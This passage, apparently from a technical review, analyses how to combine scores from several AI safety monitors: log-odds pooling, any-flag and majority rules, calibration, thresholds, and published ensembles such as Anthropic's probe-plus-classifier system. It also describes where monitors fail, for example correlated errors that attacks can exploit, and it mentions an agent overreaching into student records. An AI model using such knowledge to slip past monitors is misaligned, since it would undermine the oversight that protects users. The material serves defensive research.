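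They also measured decision costs at five thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8, where a false block has cost c and a miss has cost 1 − c. At a threshold of 0.5, averaging the scores, averaging their log-odds and adding their log-odds all gave the same cost. This must happen with two sources and equal weights, because each of the three results exceeds 0.5 exactly when the two scores add up to more than 1. At a threshold of 0.2, where a miss is four times as bad as a false block, averaging independent evidence gave a cost of 0.182 per case, about 10% above the minimum of 0.165. The opposite mistake, adding log-odds when only one of two cases applies, also raised the cost at 0.2 and 0.8.

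A developer who compares formulas by accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 could therefore conclude that the choice of formula makes no difference. The 10% figure is a poor guide to what a deployed system would lose, because safety thresholds are usually lower than 0.2 and harm is much rarer than in these simulations. The opening example suggests that the differences can be much larger under those conditions.

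### Counting the same evidence twice

Adding log-odds goes wrong when monitors overlap. Suppose prevalence is 1% and a guard model scores a request 0.04, which multiplies the odds of harm by about four. If the operator adds the log-odds of a second copy of the same guard, the pooled score rises to 0.15, and with five copies it reaches 0.92, even though the extra copies add no information. Averaging gives 0.04 however many copies there are.

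Real monitors are rarely exact copies of each other or independent. Tammet and colleagues simulated two sources, each with one shared observation and one of its own. When both sources' log-odds got the same weight, the best value was 0.6, between the 0.5 that suits copies and the 1 that suits independent sources. That weight still left an excess log loss of 0.044 bits, because the right correction depends on whether a score came from the shared or the separate observation, and a fixed weight cannot adjust for that.

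An operator can let the labels determine the size of the correction by fitting

pooled log-odds = b + w₁ × (log-odds of monitor 1) + w₂ × (log-odds of monitor 2)

to minimise log loss, which is logistic regression. Monitors that overlap or exaggerate get smaller weights, and the constant b takes care of prevalence. These are still fit weights, but unlike BMA's they don't require one monitor to be right.

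### Blocking when any monitor flags

Many systems don't use a pooling formula and block whenever any monitor flags. If the monitors share a threshold, this is the same as applying that threshold to the highest score. The rule is right if a flag from one monitor is enough to justify blocking even when none of the others flags. Monitors for different kinds of harm can meet this condition, since a request for a nerve agent is just as dangerous when a malware monitor doesn't flag it. Whether the condition holds also depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false block. It held for A and B when a miss was as bad as 19 false blocks, but not for A and B2 when a miss was as bad as five.

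False blocks accumulate under this rule. Three monitors that each falsely flag 1% of benign requests together block 1% if they all flag the same requests, 2.97% if their mistakes are independent, and 3% if no two flag the same request. Among 99,900 benign requests, that means 999 to 2,997 false blocks. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the matching limits for misses. Three monitors that miss 20%, 30% and 40% of harmful requests together miss at most 20%, and only 2.4% if their misses are independent. The combined monitors never miss more harmful requests than the monitor with the lowest miss rate, but they always block at least as many benign requests as the one with the highest false-flag rate.

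To keep the total false-flag rate at 1%, the operator has to set a stricter threshold on each monitor. Limiting each of the three to a third of a per cent is enough, however much their false flags overlap (the Bonferroni correction). If the false flags are independent, the limit for each monitor can be 0.334%. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that its own comparison omits this adjustment. The study tested whether alarms based on safety classifiers detected changes in incoming traffic. The best single classifier detected 46 of 49 changes, and a pair detected 48. A third classifier detected no additional changes, so it could only add false alarms.

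*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of the any-flag rule inside a single small guard model. The model predicts whether each prompt is safe, which of 14 harm categories it falls into and which of 11 jailbreak strategies it uses. The table shows F1 scores, which penalise both missed harm and false alarms, for four ways of turning these predictions into a verdict.

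| A prompt is unsafe if the model flags it for | OpenAI Moderation | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 73.0 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.0 |
| Safety or a harm category | 69.0 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.7 |
| Safety or a jailbreak strategy | 70.3 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 87.2 |
| Any of the three | 66.9 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 87.3 |

The average scores hardly differ, but the scores on individual benchmarks do. Extra flags helped on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, which consist largely of plainly harmful prompts and so have few harmless ones to block by mistake. On OpenAI Moderation, which has more borderline prompts, using all three flags lowered the score by 6.1 points. Zaratiana and colleagues chose "safety or a harm category" as their default because it has the best average. Since live traffic is mostly benign, OpenAI Moderation is probably the better guide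 for a deployed system, and its results favour using the safety prediction alone. For model responses, adding the harm categories raised the score by 2.1 points on HarmBench and lowered it by up to 0.9 on the other three benchmarks, leaving the average unchanged.

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to systems of several AI agents and to four possible outcomes. A safeguard can allow an event, send the agent feedback so that it can correct itself, ask the user to confirm, or block it. When safeguards disagree, the most restrictive outcome applies. Kachuee and colleagues chose this rule because it is predictable and needs no further model.

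In tests on six benchmarks, the share of attacks that succeeded against agents running on GPT-5.6-Terra fell from 27.1% to 4.8%. Success on harmless tasks stayed above the lower end of the unguarded system's 95% confidence interval, as the tests required. An ablation shows why the any-flag rule suits this system. Checks inside each agent reduced the attack success rate to 7.8%, checks of the messages between agents reduced it only to 21.7%, and the two together reduced it to 5.1%. In one case, the agent-level checks let through a request that expanded a quiz for one student into access to every student's records, and a check of the agent's permitted role blocked it. The layers detect different things, as the any-flag rule requires. A false alarm also does less harm when it leads to one of the milder outcomes instead of a block. However, the ablation varied the layers and kept the rule fixed,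 so it doesn't measure how much of the improvement is due to the rule.

### Majority votes

A majority vote needs monitors that are right more often than not and that make independent errors. If three monitors each err independently 20% of the time, their majority errs 10.4% of the time. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that if errors are correlated, the majority can err more often than its average member, but at most twice as often. In Grünwald and Langford's example, the error rate rose from a third to a half.

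Language models make many of the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied 28 language models that judged facts, mathematical solutions, code and common misconceptions. They treated each model's hidden score as partly shared with the other models and partly its own. These scores had a correlation of about 0.6 between models from different families. At that correlation, by Li and Hai's formula, even an infinitely large committee of judges who are each right 80% of the time would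 err on 14% of cases. Taking a majority vote over three answers from the same model brought almost no benefit.

A majority vote also fixes the number of flags needed to block a request without considering how bad a miss is compared with a false block. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and three monitors with independent errors each catch 80% of them and falsely flag 5% of the rest. A request then has a 0.7% chance of being harmful if it gets one flag, 35% if it gets two, and 98% if it gets three. If a miss is as bad as 19 false blocks, the majority rule is right to block at two flags. If a miss is as bad as 200 false blocks, one flag should be enough, and if the two errors are equally bad, the system should block only if all three monitors flag the request.

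Li and Hai measured how much this matters by choosing the required number of votes on half of their items and testing it on the other half. They varied the cost of one kind of error from a quarter to four times that of the other. On their scale, a plain majority had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the number by cost, while treating errors as independent, reduced the loss to 52.50, and accounting for correlation reduced it to 50.77. More than four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from considering costs. They also found that when errors are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a split vote. This could happen in a safety system if attackers write prompts that fool all its monitors at once, because the absence of flags would then be partly a sign of a good attack.

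### The likelihood ratio and the best possible rule

All these rules reduce several scores to a ranking of requests and then block everything above some point. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, from 1933, identifies the best ranking. For each combination of scores, the likelihood ratio is

L = (share of harmful requests with these scores) / (share of benign requests with these scores).

The lemma states that, among all rules with a given miss rate, blocking the requests with the highest L causes the fewest false blocks. (If many requests tie at the cut-off, the rule may have to block some of them at random.)

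The proof compares the likelihood-ratio rule with a different rule that has the same miss rate. This rival must allow some requests above the cut-off and block others below it. Since the miss rates are equal, the requests it blocks below the cut-off must contain as much harm as those it allows above it. But requests below the cut-off contain more benign traffic for each unit of harm, so the rival makes more false blocks. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses the lemma to show that moving the cut-off on L traces out the best ROC curve any classifier can achieve. Ray applies the lemma to guardrails and concludes that no ensemble or wrapper using the same scores can beat the likelihood-ratio rule.

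The lemma leads to the same decisions as the cost formula. The odds that a request is harmful are the prevalence odds multiplied by L, so the operator should block when

L > (F / M) × (1 − π) / π.

If prevalence is 1% and a miss is as bad as 19 false blocks, the cut-off for L is 5.2. Blocking above this cut-off is the same as blocking when the true probability, given all the scores, is above 0.05.

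If the monitors are calibrated and independent, the sum of their log-odds is the logarithm of L plus a constant, so that formula reaches the optimum. A weighted average need not, whatever its weights. Suppose two monitors specialise in different kinds of harm. Each gives a high score to requests it recognises, and both give middling scores to harmless questions on sensitive topics:

| Scores from the two monitors | Share harmful |
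|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 30% |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 30% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2% |

An operator with a threshold of 0.05 should block the requests in the first two rows and allow those in the third. No weighted average can do this. If the weights add up to 1, at least one of the first two rows averages 0.5 or less, so a threshold low enough to block both also blocks the third. Weighted sums of log-odds fail in the same way. A rule that blocks when either score is above 0.8 gets all three right.

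*Optimal Symmetries in Binary Classification* (2024) gives the general condition that a score can be optimal only if it assigns two inputs the same value exactly when L does. With two monitors, inputs with the same weighted average lie on a straight line, parallel to the lines for other averages, while inputs with the same L can lie on curves of any shape.

By the same lemma, adding a monitor can never make the best possible rule worse, because scores that carry no information leave the likelihood ratio unchanged. It can worsen the any-flag rule, which has to act on every flag. In practice, though, operators usually have too few harmful examples to estimate L for every combination of scores, so they have to use a simpler formula.

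The lemma also assumes that blocking one request does not change the next, but with agents it can. Ray ran an agent on 389 tasks with and without a gate based on a small language model. In 34 tasks an attack succeeded only without the gate, but in five it succeeded only with the gate, because the agent acted differently after a block. With a larger model as the gate, the counts were 29 and 22. An ROC curve measured on recorded traffic does not show these effects.

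### Calibrating the monitors before pooling

Every formula that uses probabilities needs calibrated scores, but guard models have mostly not provided them. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by the model's confidence, compares confidence with accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge), and Liu and colleagues regard anything over 10% as poor. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence. On prompts altered by jailbreak attacks, WildGuard still classified well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%. Calibration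 error also varied with the chatbot that wrote the response, ranging from 10.5% to 49.4% for the original Llama Guard.

Calibration errors in newer measurements are lower but vary widely. *Guarding the Meaning* used extra training to reduce the error of Llama Guard models by 35–40%, but it was still between 23% and 29% on one benchmark. *Safety Reconstructed* (September 2026) reports errors of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard and 8.8% for LLaDA-Guard. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports 4.3% for a guard that outputs only a label. Temperature scaling, which divides all log-odds by one fitted number, cut that to 1.5%.

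LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and how probable if it were safe, and its score is the logarithm of the ratio. This estimated log likelihood ratio doesn't include the prevalence of unsafe text. An operator can therefore pool such scores from independent monitors by adding them and then adding the log-odds of the prevalence once, without having to subtract duplicate prevalence terms.

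The damage a badly calibrated monitor does depends on the formula used to combine the scores. Suppose a probe scores a request 0.9 and an overconfident guard scores it 0.0001. The average is 0.45, so a system with a threshold of 0.05 blocks the request. The average of the log-odds corresponds to a probability of 0.03, so the same system allows it. On the log-odds scale, a wrongly certain monitor can outweigh all the others, and a score of exactly 0 always does. Operators who pool log-odds should therefore recalibrate each monitor first, or at least limit how extreme its scores can be.

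Temperature scaling needs labelled data. Operators without any can use contextual calibration, which corrects a model's built-in bias towards one answer and which Liu and colleagues found worked well for prompts. Neither method is a permanent fix. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that an uncalibrated guard's confidence is unstable across chats, agent logs and custom policies, so a threshold tuned in one setting may not carry over to another.

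A low calibration error also doesn't show that scores near a low threshold are accurate. With ten equal-width groups, the usual measure puts every score from 0 to 0.1 in the same group, because each counts as at least 90% confidence in "safe". An operator with a threshold of 0.05 needs to know whether scores of 0.03 and 0.08 are accurate, but the measure doesn't assess them separately.

### Re-tuning the threshold after pooling

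The pooled score can be miscalibrated even when each monitor is calibrated. Tammet and colleagues cite a 2010 proof by Ranjan and Gneiting that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated because its probabilities are not extreme enough. The operator therefore has to recalibrate the pooled score or move the threshold. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) notes that recalibrating with a formula whose output always rises with the score keeps the requests in the same order.

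Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. Monitor P gives a score of 0.5 to 100 requests, half of them harmful. Monitor Q does the same for 100 different requests, which include the other 50 harmful ones. Both monitors score everything else 0.005. With equal weights, each of the 200 requests that one monitor scored 0.5 gets a pooled score of about 0.25, although half of them are harmful. If a false block costs 1 and a miss costs 2, the operator's threshold is 1/3, so the system allows all 200 requests and the 100 misses cost 200. With the threshold lowered to 0.2, the system blocks all 200, which catches every harmful request and makes 100 false blocks, for a cost of 100.

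Now suppose that P has all the weight. The requests that Q flags then have a pooled score of 0.005, the same as the harmless majority, so no threshold can separate the two groups. The operator can block only what P flags, at a cost of 150, or lower the threshold until the system blocks everything, at a cost of 9,900. Coarse scores cause the same problem. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a guard that reasons before answering put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. When its false-positive rate was limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its catch rate, and there were almost no intermediate scores at which to set a better threshold.

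Unless one monitor has all the weight, re-tuning the threshold can make up for weights that look bad. If P has 99% of the weight, the requests that Q flags get a pooled score of 0.01, which is still twice that of the majority, so a threshold of 0.007 catches them. In the earlier example, giving A 90% of the weight raises the cost from 603 to 880 at a threshold of 0.05, but lowering the threshold to 0.01 brings it back to 603. Re-tuning works this well in these examples because each monitor gives only two scores. If P's low scores varied between 0.001 and 0.03, as a real monitor's might, that variation would obscure Q's small contribution.

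Costs can also be taken into account at this stage without changing the weights. Brümmer and Doddington (2013), in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*, calibrated a system that recognises speakers by their voices. They converted its scores to log-odds with a straight-line formula, which cannot be accurate at every threshold. Logistic regression, the standard way to fit the line, also took into account thresholds that their application would never use. Scoring rules that emphasised the relevant thresholds gave better decisions on about 80 million test trials. Another method did about equally well without requiring the thresholds to be specified in advance. It replaces the straight line with the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises, so it can be accurate at every threshold if there is enough data. Brümmer and Doddington had about 120 million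 scores for calibration and warn that the advantage of emphasising the relevant thresholds may not hold for small calibration sets.

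## What published ensembles of safety classifiers show

Several teams have published how their ensembles of safety monitors work. None of the systems described below used BMA, and most have no tuned weights. Anthropic's is the main exception and comes with the most evidence.

### Anthropic's probe and classifier

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Anthropic tested pairs drawn from three monitors. One was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, the model it protected. The other two were language models trained to classify exchanges, a small one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and an extra-small one about a third of its size. All three monitored exchanges for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

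For each pair of monitors, Anthropic averaged the log-odds, with weight α on one and 1 − α on the other. It set the threshold so that the system refused 0.1% of the chats in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations that stood in for benign traffic. It then picked the α that let through the fewest successful attacks, rather than the one with the lowest log loss, so these are decision weights.

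The attacks came from about 7,000 exchanges in which people hired to test the safeguards had tried to obtain harmful information. Anthropic included only testers whose exchanges had never been used to train a classifier. A language model graded each reply for harmful detail, and an attack counted as a miss if the reply was harmful and the monitors never flagged it.

Alone, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, fewer than the extra-small classifier and almost as few as the small one. Combining the probe with the small classifier gave the lowest rate, well below that of either alone. Combining the two language-model classifiers helped only modestly. The probe probably helped more because its ranking of the exchanges correlated less with the small classifier's ranking than the extra-small classifier's did. This lower correlation probably comes from differences in the monitors' inputs.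 The training data can't explain it, because all three monitors learned from the same kind of data, and the probe's labels came from another classifier.

Equal weights were close to optimal for the probe and the small classifier, so searching for the best α gained little. Even that small gain is somewhat overstated, because Anthropic tuned α on the same exchanges it used to report the result. The bias is probably slight, since there was only one number to tune and there were thousands of exchanges. It does not affect the result for equal weights, which need no tuning.

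The result also depends on the two monitors having log-odds on similar scales, perhaps because they shared training data. A monitor with inflated log-odds would have needed a smaller weight.

Anthropic does not report which weights would have minimised log loss, so it is unknown whether logistic regression would also have produced a weight near one half. Any weight near the middle would have done about as well as the one Anthropic's search found. With 7,000 exchanges, BMA would almost certainly have selected one monitor and lost the benefit of combining the two.

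Anthropic also took the decision into account when it trained the probe. The probe scores a reply token by token, and a single flag stops the reply, so one false alarm spoils a harmless answer. Ordinary log loss, averaged over tokens, doesn't reflect this. Anthropic therefore gave more weight to the loss on tokens where the probe predicted harm most confidently, and averaged the log-odds over 16 tokens at a time. Either change reduced the share of successful attacks at the same refusal rate, and the two together worked best. Changing the loss to suit the decision clearly helped here, although the changes accounted for how the system uses the scores, not for how much worse a miss is than a false block.

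### The production version

The production system, which Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. This differs little from equal weighting. If the probe's log-odds are 2 (a probability of 88%) and the classifier's are −2 (12%), the pooled log-odds are 0.2 instead of 0. Even when the two disagree this much, the decision changes only if the equally weighted score was already close to the threshold.

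Routing probably affects more decisions than those weights do. The probe reads all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the classifier. The classifier has a weight of zero on the other 94.5%, so it cannot catch a harmful exchange that the probe scored too low. The probe's threshold for escalation can be low because, as Anthropic explains, a wrongly escalated exchange goes to a better classifier instead of being refused. In the threshold formula, F at this stage is only some extra computation.

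Anthropic ran the system on live traffic in December 2025 without acting on its classifications. It flagged 0.05% of queries, or fewer than one in a hundred of those the probe escalated. This is well below the original Constitutional Classifiers' 0.38%, but two intermediate versions without a probe had refused only 0.038% and 0.036% of production traffic. The new system's clear advantage over the second of these, a two-stage cascade of language-model classifiers, is that it needs about an eighth of the computation.

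The red-teaming results are good but don't establish that the ensemble is more robust than that cascade. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the ensemble over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which Anthropic defines as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. No attack worked on all eight. In the cascade, testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, they would have found 1.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 48% of the time. The two systems also protected different models.

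### AEGIS and the choice of loss

Two years earlier, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) had applied exponential weighting to guard models in *AEGIS*. Two of their three guards were retrained versions of Llama Guard, and the third was based on a 43-billion-parameter Nvidia model. For each prompt, the system picks one guard at random according to the weights and follows its verdict. With their setting of η = 0.05, each error cuts a guard's weight by about 5%.

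AEGIS bases its loss on the gap between the guard's verdict, 0 or 1, and the right answer, which it receives as feedback. A miss and a false block therefore count the same. This makes its weights decision weights, but they suit an operator who considers both errors equally bad.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on prompts from OpenAI's moderation data set (1,680 samples), with GPT-4 judging each prompt in place of a human. The system gradually settled on the best single guard, so an operator doesn't have to know in advance which guard suits its traffic. A variant that adds random noise to the weights can switch more readily if a different guard becomes the best. But the system always follows one guard at a time, so it can't benefit from guards that catch different things, as Anthropic's pair did. Which guard it treats as best also depends on GPT-4's judgments of what is harmful.

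The two versions of Llama Guard illustrate why the loss matters. Ghosh and colleagues labelled some training examples "Needs Caution" because they were ambiguous. The defensive version learned to treat these as unsafe, and the permissive version as safe. On OpenAI's data, the defensive and permissive versions rank prompts almost equally well, with areas under the precision-recall curve of 0.844 and 0.847. But their F1 scores, which depend on where each version separates safe prompts from unsafe ones, are 0.68 and 0.77. On Nvidia's own test set, the defensive version has the higher F1 score, at 0.85 compared with 0.76.

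Choosing between these two guards therefore mostly means choosing a threshold. Using a loss that counts errors equally amounts to choosing that threshold as if M equalled F. Ghosh and colleagues did not try it, but an operator who considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false positive could keep the algorithm and multiply the loss for each miss by 19, which might well move the weight to the defensive version.

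### BAGEL: equal weights and a threshold set by F1

*Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes BAGEL, a system built from nine copies of a small Meta classifier with 86 million parameters, each trained on a different data set of malicious and benign prompts. BAGEL uses five of the nine copies for each prompt. A router predicts which copy is most suitable from simple features such as the prompt's length and its share of capital letters. BAGEL then adds four others at random and averages the five probabilities with equal weights.

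On about 168,000 held-out prompts, BAGEL missed 9.5% of malicious prompts and blocked 6.6% of benign ones. Using all nine copies reduced these rates to about 8% and 5%. The router chose the right specialist only about 80% of the time, but a version that always chose the right one did about equally well.

Hassan and colleagues also tried using the right specialist alone. It made fewer false blocks but missed far more malicious prompts than the average did. A router that picks one monitor for each prompt is a more flexible version of BMA, which in effect picks one for all prompts. Here, even a perfect router would have done worse than averaging the monitor it picked with four others picked at random. A threshold tuned for the specialists alone might have narrowed the gap.

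BAGEL doesn't use costs to set its weights, but its threshold implies a cost ratio. Hassan and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised F1, which is

F1 = 2 × (malicious prompts caught) / (prompts flagged + malicious prompts).

Flagging one more prompt that has probability p of being malicious adds an average of 2p to the top of this fraction and 1 to the bottom, so it raises F1 if p is more than half the current F1. With an F1 of 0.922, the system should block prompts whose true probability of being malicious is above about 0.46, which implies that a miss is about 1.2 times as bad as a false block.

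That holds for the test set, where, judging by the reported scores, roughly half the prompts were malicious. In traffic with one attack in 1,000, the same threshold on the same scores implies that missing an attack is nearly 1,200 times as bad as blocking a benign prompt. At BAGEL's error rates, the system would block about 73 benign prompts for every attack it caught. The quality of the weights would make little difference until an operator chose a different threshold.

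BAGEL did much better on this test than several established services. OpenAI's Moderation API, for example, missed 88.1% of malicious prompts and had a false-block rate of 2.4%. But BAGEL was trained on other parts of the same nine data sets, and OpenAI's service mainly detects harmful content, not the hidden instructions that many of these prompts contain.

### HeteroGuard: which monitors get a vote

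*HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combined three judges by simple majority vote. It tested all 20 possible groups of three from a pool of six general language models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Each group judged the replies of five chatbots to 5,000 prompts. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, provided the reference labels.

Every judge in a group has one vote, and leaving a judge out is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero, so the differences between groups give some idea of how much the weights can matter. For replies by the chatbot Qwen3-14B, the middle half of the 20 groups had false-block rates between 5.4% and 18.6%, even though the groups used the same prompt and voting rule and differed only in their members. An operator whose monitors vary in quality has a lot to gain from removing the weak ones, even if it weights the rest equally.

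Chen and colleagues compared the mixed groups with three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, which also voted by majority, and with Llama Guard 3 alone. Mixing helped in some cases. For the chatbot GLM-4-9B, the median mixed group had fewer false blocks than the three copies (3.5% against 5.4%) but caught less harm (43.6% against 49.6%). For the two Qwen chatbots, the mixed groups caught more harm but had more false blocks.

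Which option is best then depends on the costs. About 6% of the replies by Qwen3.5-9B were harmful, so 10,000 replies would contain about 600 harmful ones. The reported rates imply the following:

| Monitors | Harm caught | False-block rate | Cost if a miss equals 2 false blocks | Cost if a miss equals 19 false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median group of three different judges | 68.2% | 12.9% | 1,594 | 4,838 |
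| Three copies of one judge | 36.6% | 4.8% | 1,212 | 7,679 |
| Llama Guard 3 alone | 13.2% | 0.6% | 1,098 | 9,952 |

Llama Guard 3 is cheapest if a miss is as bad as two false blocks, and the mixed group is cheapest by a wide margin if it is as bad as 19. Between ratios of about 2.8 and 4, the three copies have the lowest cost. (The figures for the mixed group are medians over 20 groups, so no single group need have had exactly these rates.)

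The ranking of these guards does change with the cost ratio, but each guard runs at a single fixed setting. The judges answer only 0 or 1, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. If they had given probabilities, the operator might have lowered the threshold on Llama Guard or raised it on the mixed group instead of replacing one with the other. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the threshold. Chen and colleagues leave weighted voting to future work.

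### Deferring doubtful cases

*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, describes a system in which a small guard classifies the inputs it is confident about and passes the rest to a larger guard. For any given input, one guard's decision has all the weight. Combining the guards this way requires learning when the small guard's confidence is reliable, which is a matter of calibration.

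The study covered 18 guards from four families on ten benchmarks. Before correction, their calibration errors ranged from 6% to 28%. Standard corrections such as temperature scaling reduced the error to less than 2.5% in most cases. After correction, a cascade from a 2-billion-parameter guard to an 8-billion-parameter one came within one percentage point of the larger guard's accuracy at 55% lower cost. If cost is proportional to size, the smaller guard must have sent about a fifth of the inputs to the larger one.

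*UniGuard* reports a similar test of a guard with 0.6 billion parameters, using a confidence threshold chosen so that the guard would handle at least 80% of a development set by itself. On new benchmarks, the calibrated guard handled about three-quarters of the cases, close to the 80% target, but a version trained without the calibration step handled only about two-fifths. The uncalibrated version could still look accurate on the cases it handled, because they were all easy.

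In these systems, better-fitting probabilities save money, and the fit of the scores matters more than the weights. But accuracy, the measure in the 2B-to-8B result, treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If the small guard scores a request 0.06, it is 94% confident that the request is safe, so a rule based on confidence would probably let it decide. For an operator with a threshold of 0.05, however, that score is close to the threshold, and the request should go to the larger guard. Such an operator should defer inputs that score near its own threshold rather than near 0.5.

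### Error rates of guards and gates in 2026

Whether weights matter in deployment depends on how often current monitors make each kind of error. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports both error rates for four downloadable guards tested on the same items, averaged over several benchmarks. The last two columns apply these rates to 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

| Guard | False blocks | Misses | Calibration error | Cost if a miss equals 19 false blocks | Cost if a miss equals 200 false blocks |
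|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% | 1,330 | 10,416 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 1,131 | 7,375 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% | 1,504 | 3,477 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% | 2,169 | 5,191 |

Aegis has the lowest calibration error but produces more misses and more false blocks than WildGuard. An operator who chose Aegis for its calibration would get worse decisions than with WildGuard, however they weighed misses against false blocks, at least with each guard's standard settings. Calibration error, unlike log loss, ignores how well a guard separates harmful from benign inputs. Llama Guard 3 leads to better decisions than WildGuard if a miss is less than about 35 times as bad as a false block.

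*Safety Reconstructed* does report log loss. Two of its guards are almost tied on F1, LLaDA-Guard with 84.91 and WildGuard with 84.83, but WildGuard ranks worse on both log loss and the Brier score. BMA would have strongly favoured LLaDA-Guard, even though the two guards' decisions were about equally good by F1. This would have done no harm, because LLaDA-Guard also wrongly blocked fewer harmless prompts that look harmful.

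A guard's overall rates can hide large differences between kinds of harm. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested guards on 100 harmful exchanges in each of 11 categories. In the sexual content category, Qwen3Guard in strict mode caught all 100, while gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model acting as a judge, caught 92.2% on average. For privacy violations, gpt-oss-120b caught 98.2% and Qwen3Guard caught 93.0%. Some of these differences are within the margin of error, but they suggest that an operator with enough data might do better with different weights for each kind of harm.

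Companies publish much more about how often their commercial gates act than about what those gates miss. An operator can count blocked requests automatically, but finding misses requires someone to examine the traffic that the system allowed. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which is a share of queries rather than sessions. If a session had 20 exchanges and triggers were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges.

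The false-block rate can also be much higher for some users than the average. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's safeguards lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. These are exam questions, asked with no intent to build a weapon. For a working scientist, this gate was far more disruptive than one would expect from the 5% figure.

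The company's later changes concerned the classifiers and the threshold. Anthropic set a larger safety margin of precautionary blocks for Fable 5 than for earlier models. After the August update for biology, it made another for cybersecurity, and *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wider margin in cybersecurity because the model is more capable, but reduced false blocks below the level at Fable 5's launch. The safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. In these changes, a higher cost of misses moves the boundary, consistent with the formula F / (F + M). Anthropic does not mention changing any weights.

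Miss rates are harder to find and are often measured against another classifier. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude assess each of its own conversations after replying. On Fable 5, with a false-positive rate of 1%, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The remaining 22% are misses only if the stronger classifier was right. Anthropic uses the method as an extra layer of monitoring, where a flag can lead to human review, so it can tolerate a 1% false-positive rate, which would be very high for a gate.

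OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how well the model resists jailbreaks with the production classifiers switched off, so those tests don't measure the classifiers' combined miss rate.

### A direct comparison of the two kinds of weight

As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare the decisions that result from applying fit weights and decision weights to the same guard models. Such an experiment would be fairly simple, because researchers could run several existing guard models on the same inputs, save the scores, and do everything else on the saved scores.

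The researchers could reasonably choose four monitors that differ in the information they use or how they were trained, such as a probe, two guard models from different families, and a general language model that returns a probability. The inputs should include ordinary benign traffic, benign requests on sensitive subjects, and many kinds of attack. The researchers would divide the inputs into three parts, keeping all variants of an attack in the same part, and then proceed as follows.

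1. On the first part, they calibrate each monitor separately. Otherwise decision weights might win only because they make up for one monitor's exaggerated scores, which temperature scaling could have fixed.
2. On the second part, they set the weights in several ways: equal weights, BMA, stacking on log loss, Gibbs weights, and a direct search for the lowest decision cost. All of these average probabilities. For averages of log-odds, they compare equal weights, logistic regression and a direct search, so that a difference between formulas does not pass for a difference between weights.
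3. They tune the threshold for every set of weights on the same data and by the same rule. They also record the results at the untuned threshold F / (F + M).
4. On the third part, they compute the cost of misses and false blocks at several ratios fixed in advance, such as 5, 19 and 200, after reweighting the inputs to a realistic prevalence. They repeat the comparison with caps on the false-block rate, since many operators use these.
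5. They count the inputs on which two sets of weights lead to different decisions, and check how many of those decisions each set got right.

The last step addresses the practical question most directly, because two sets of weights may differ greatly and still block the same requests, as in the example of A and B.

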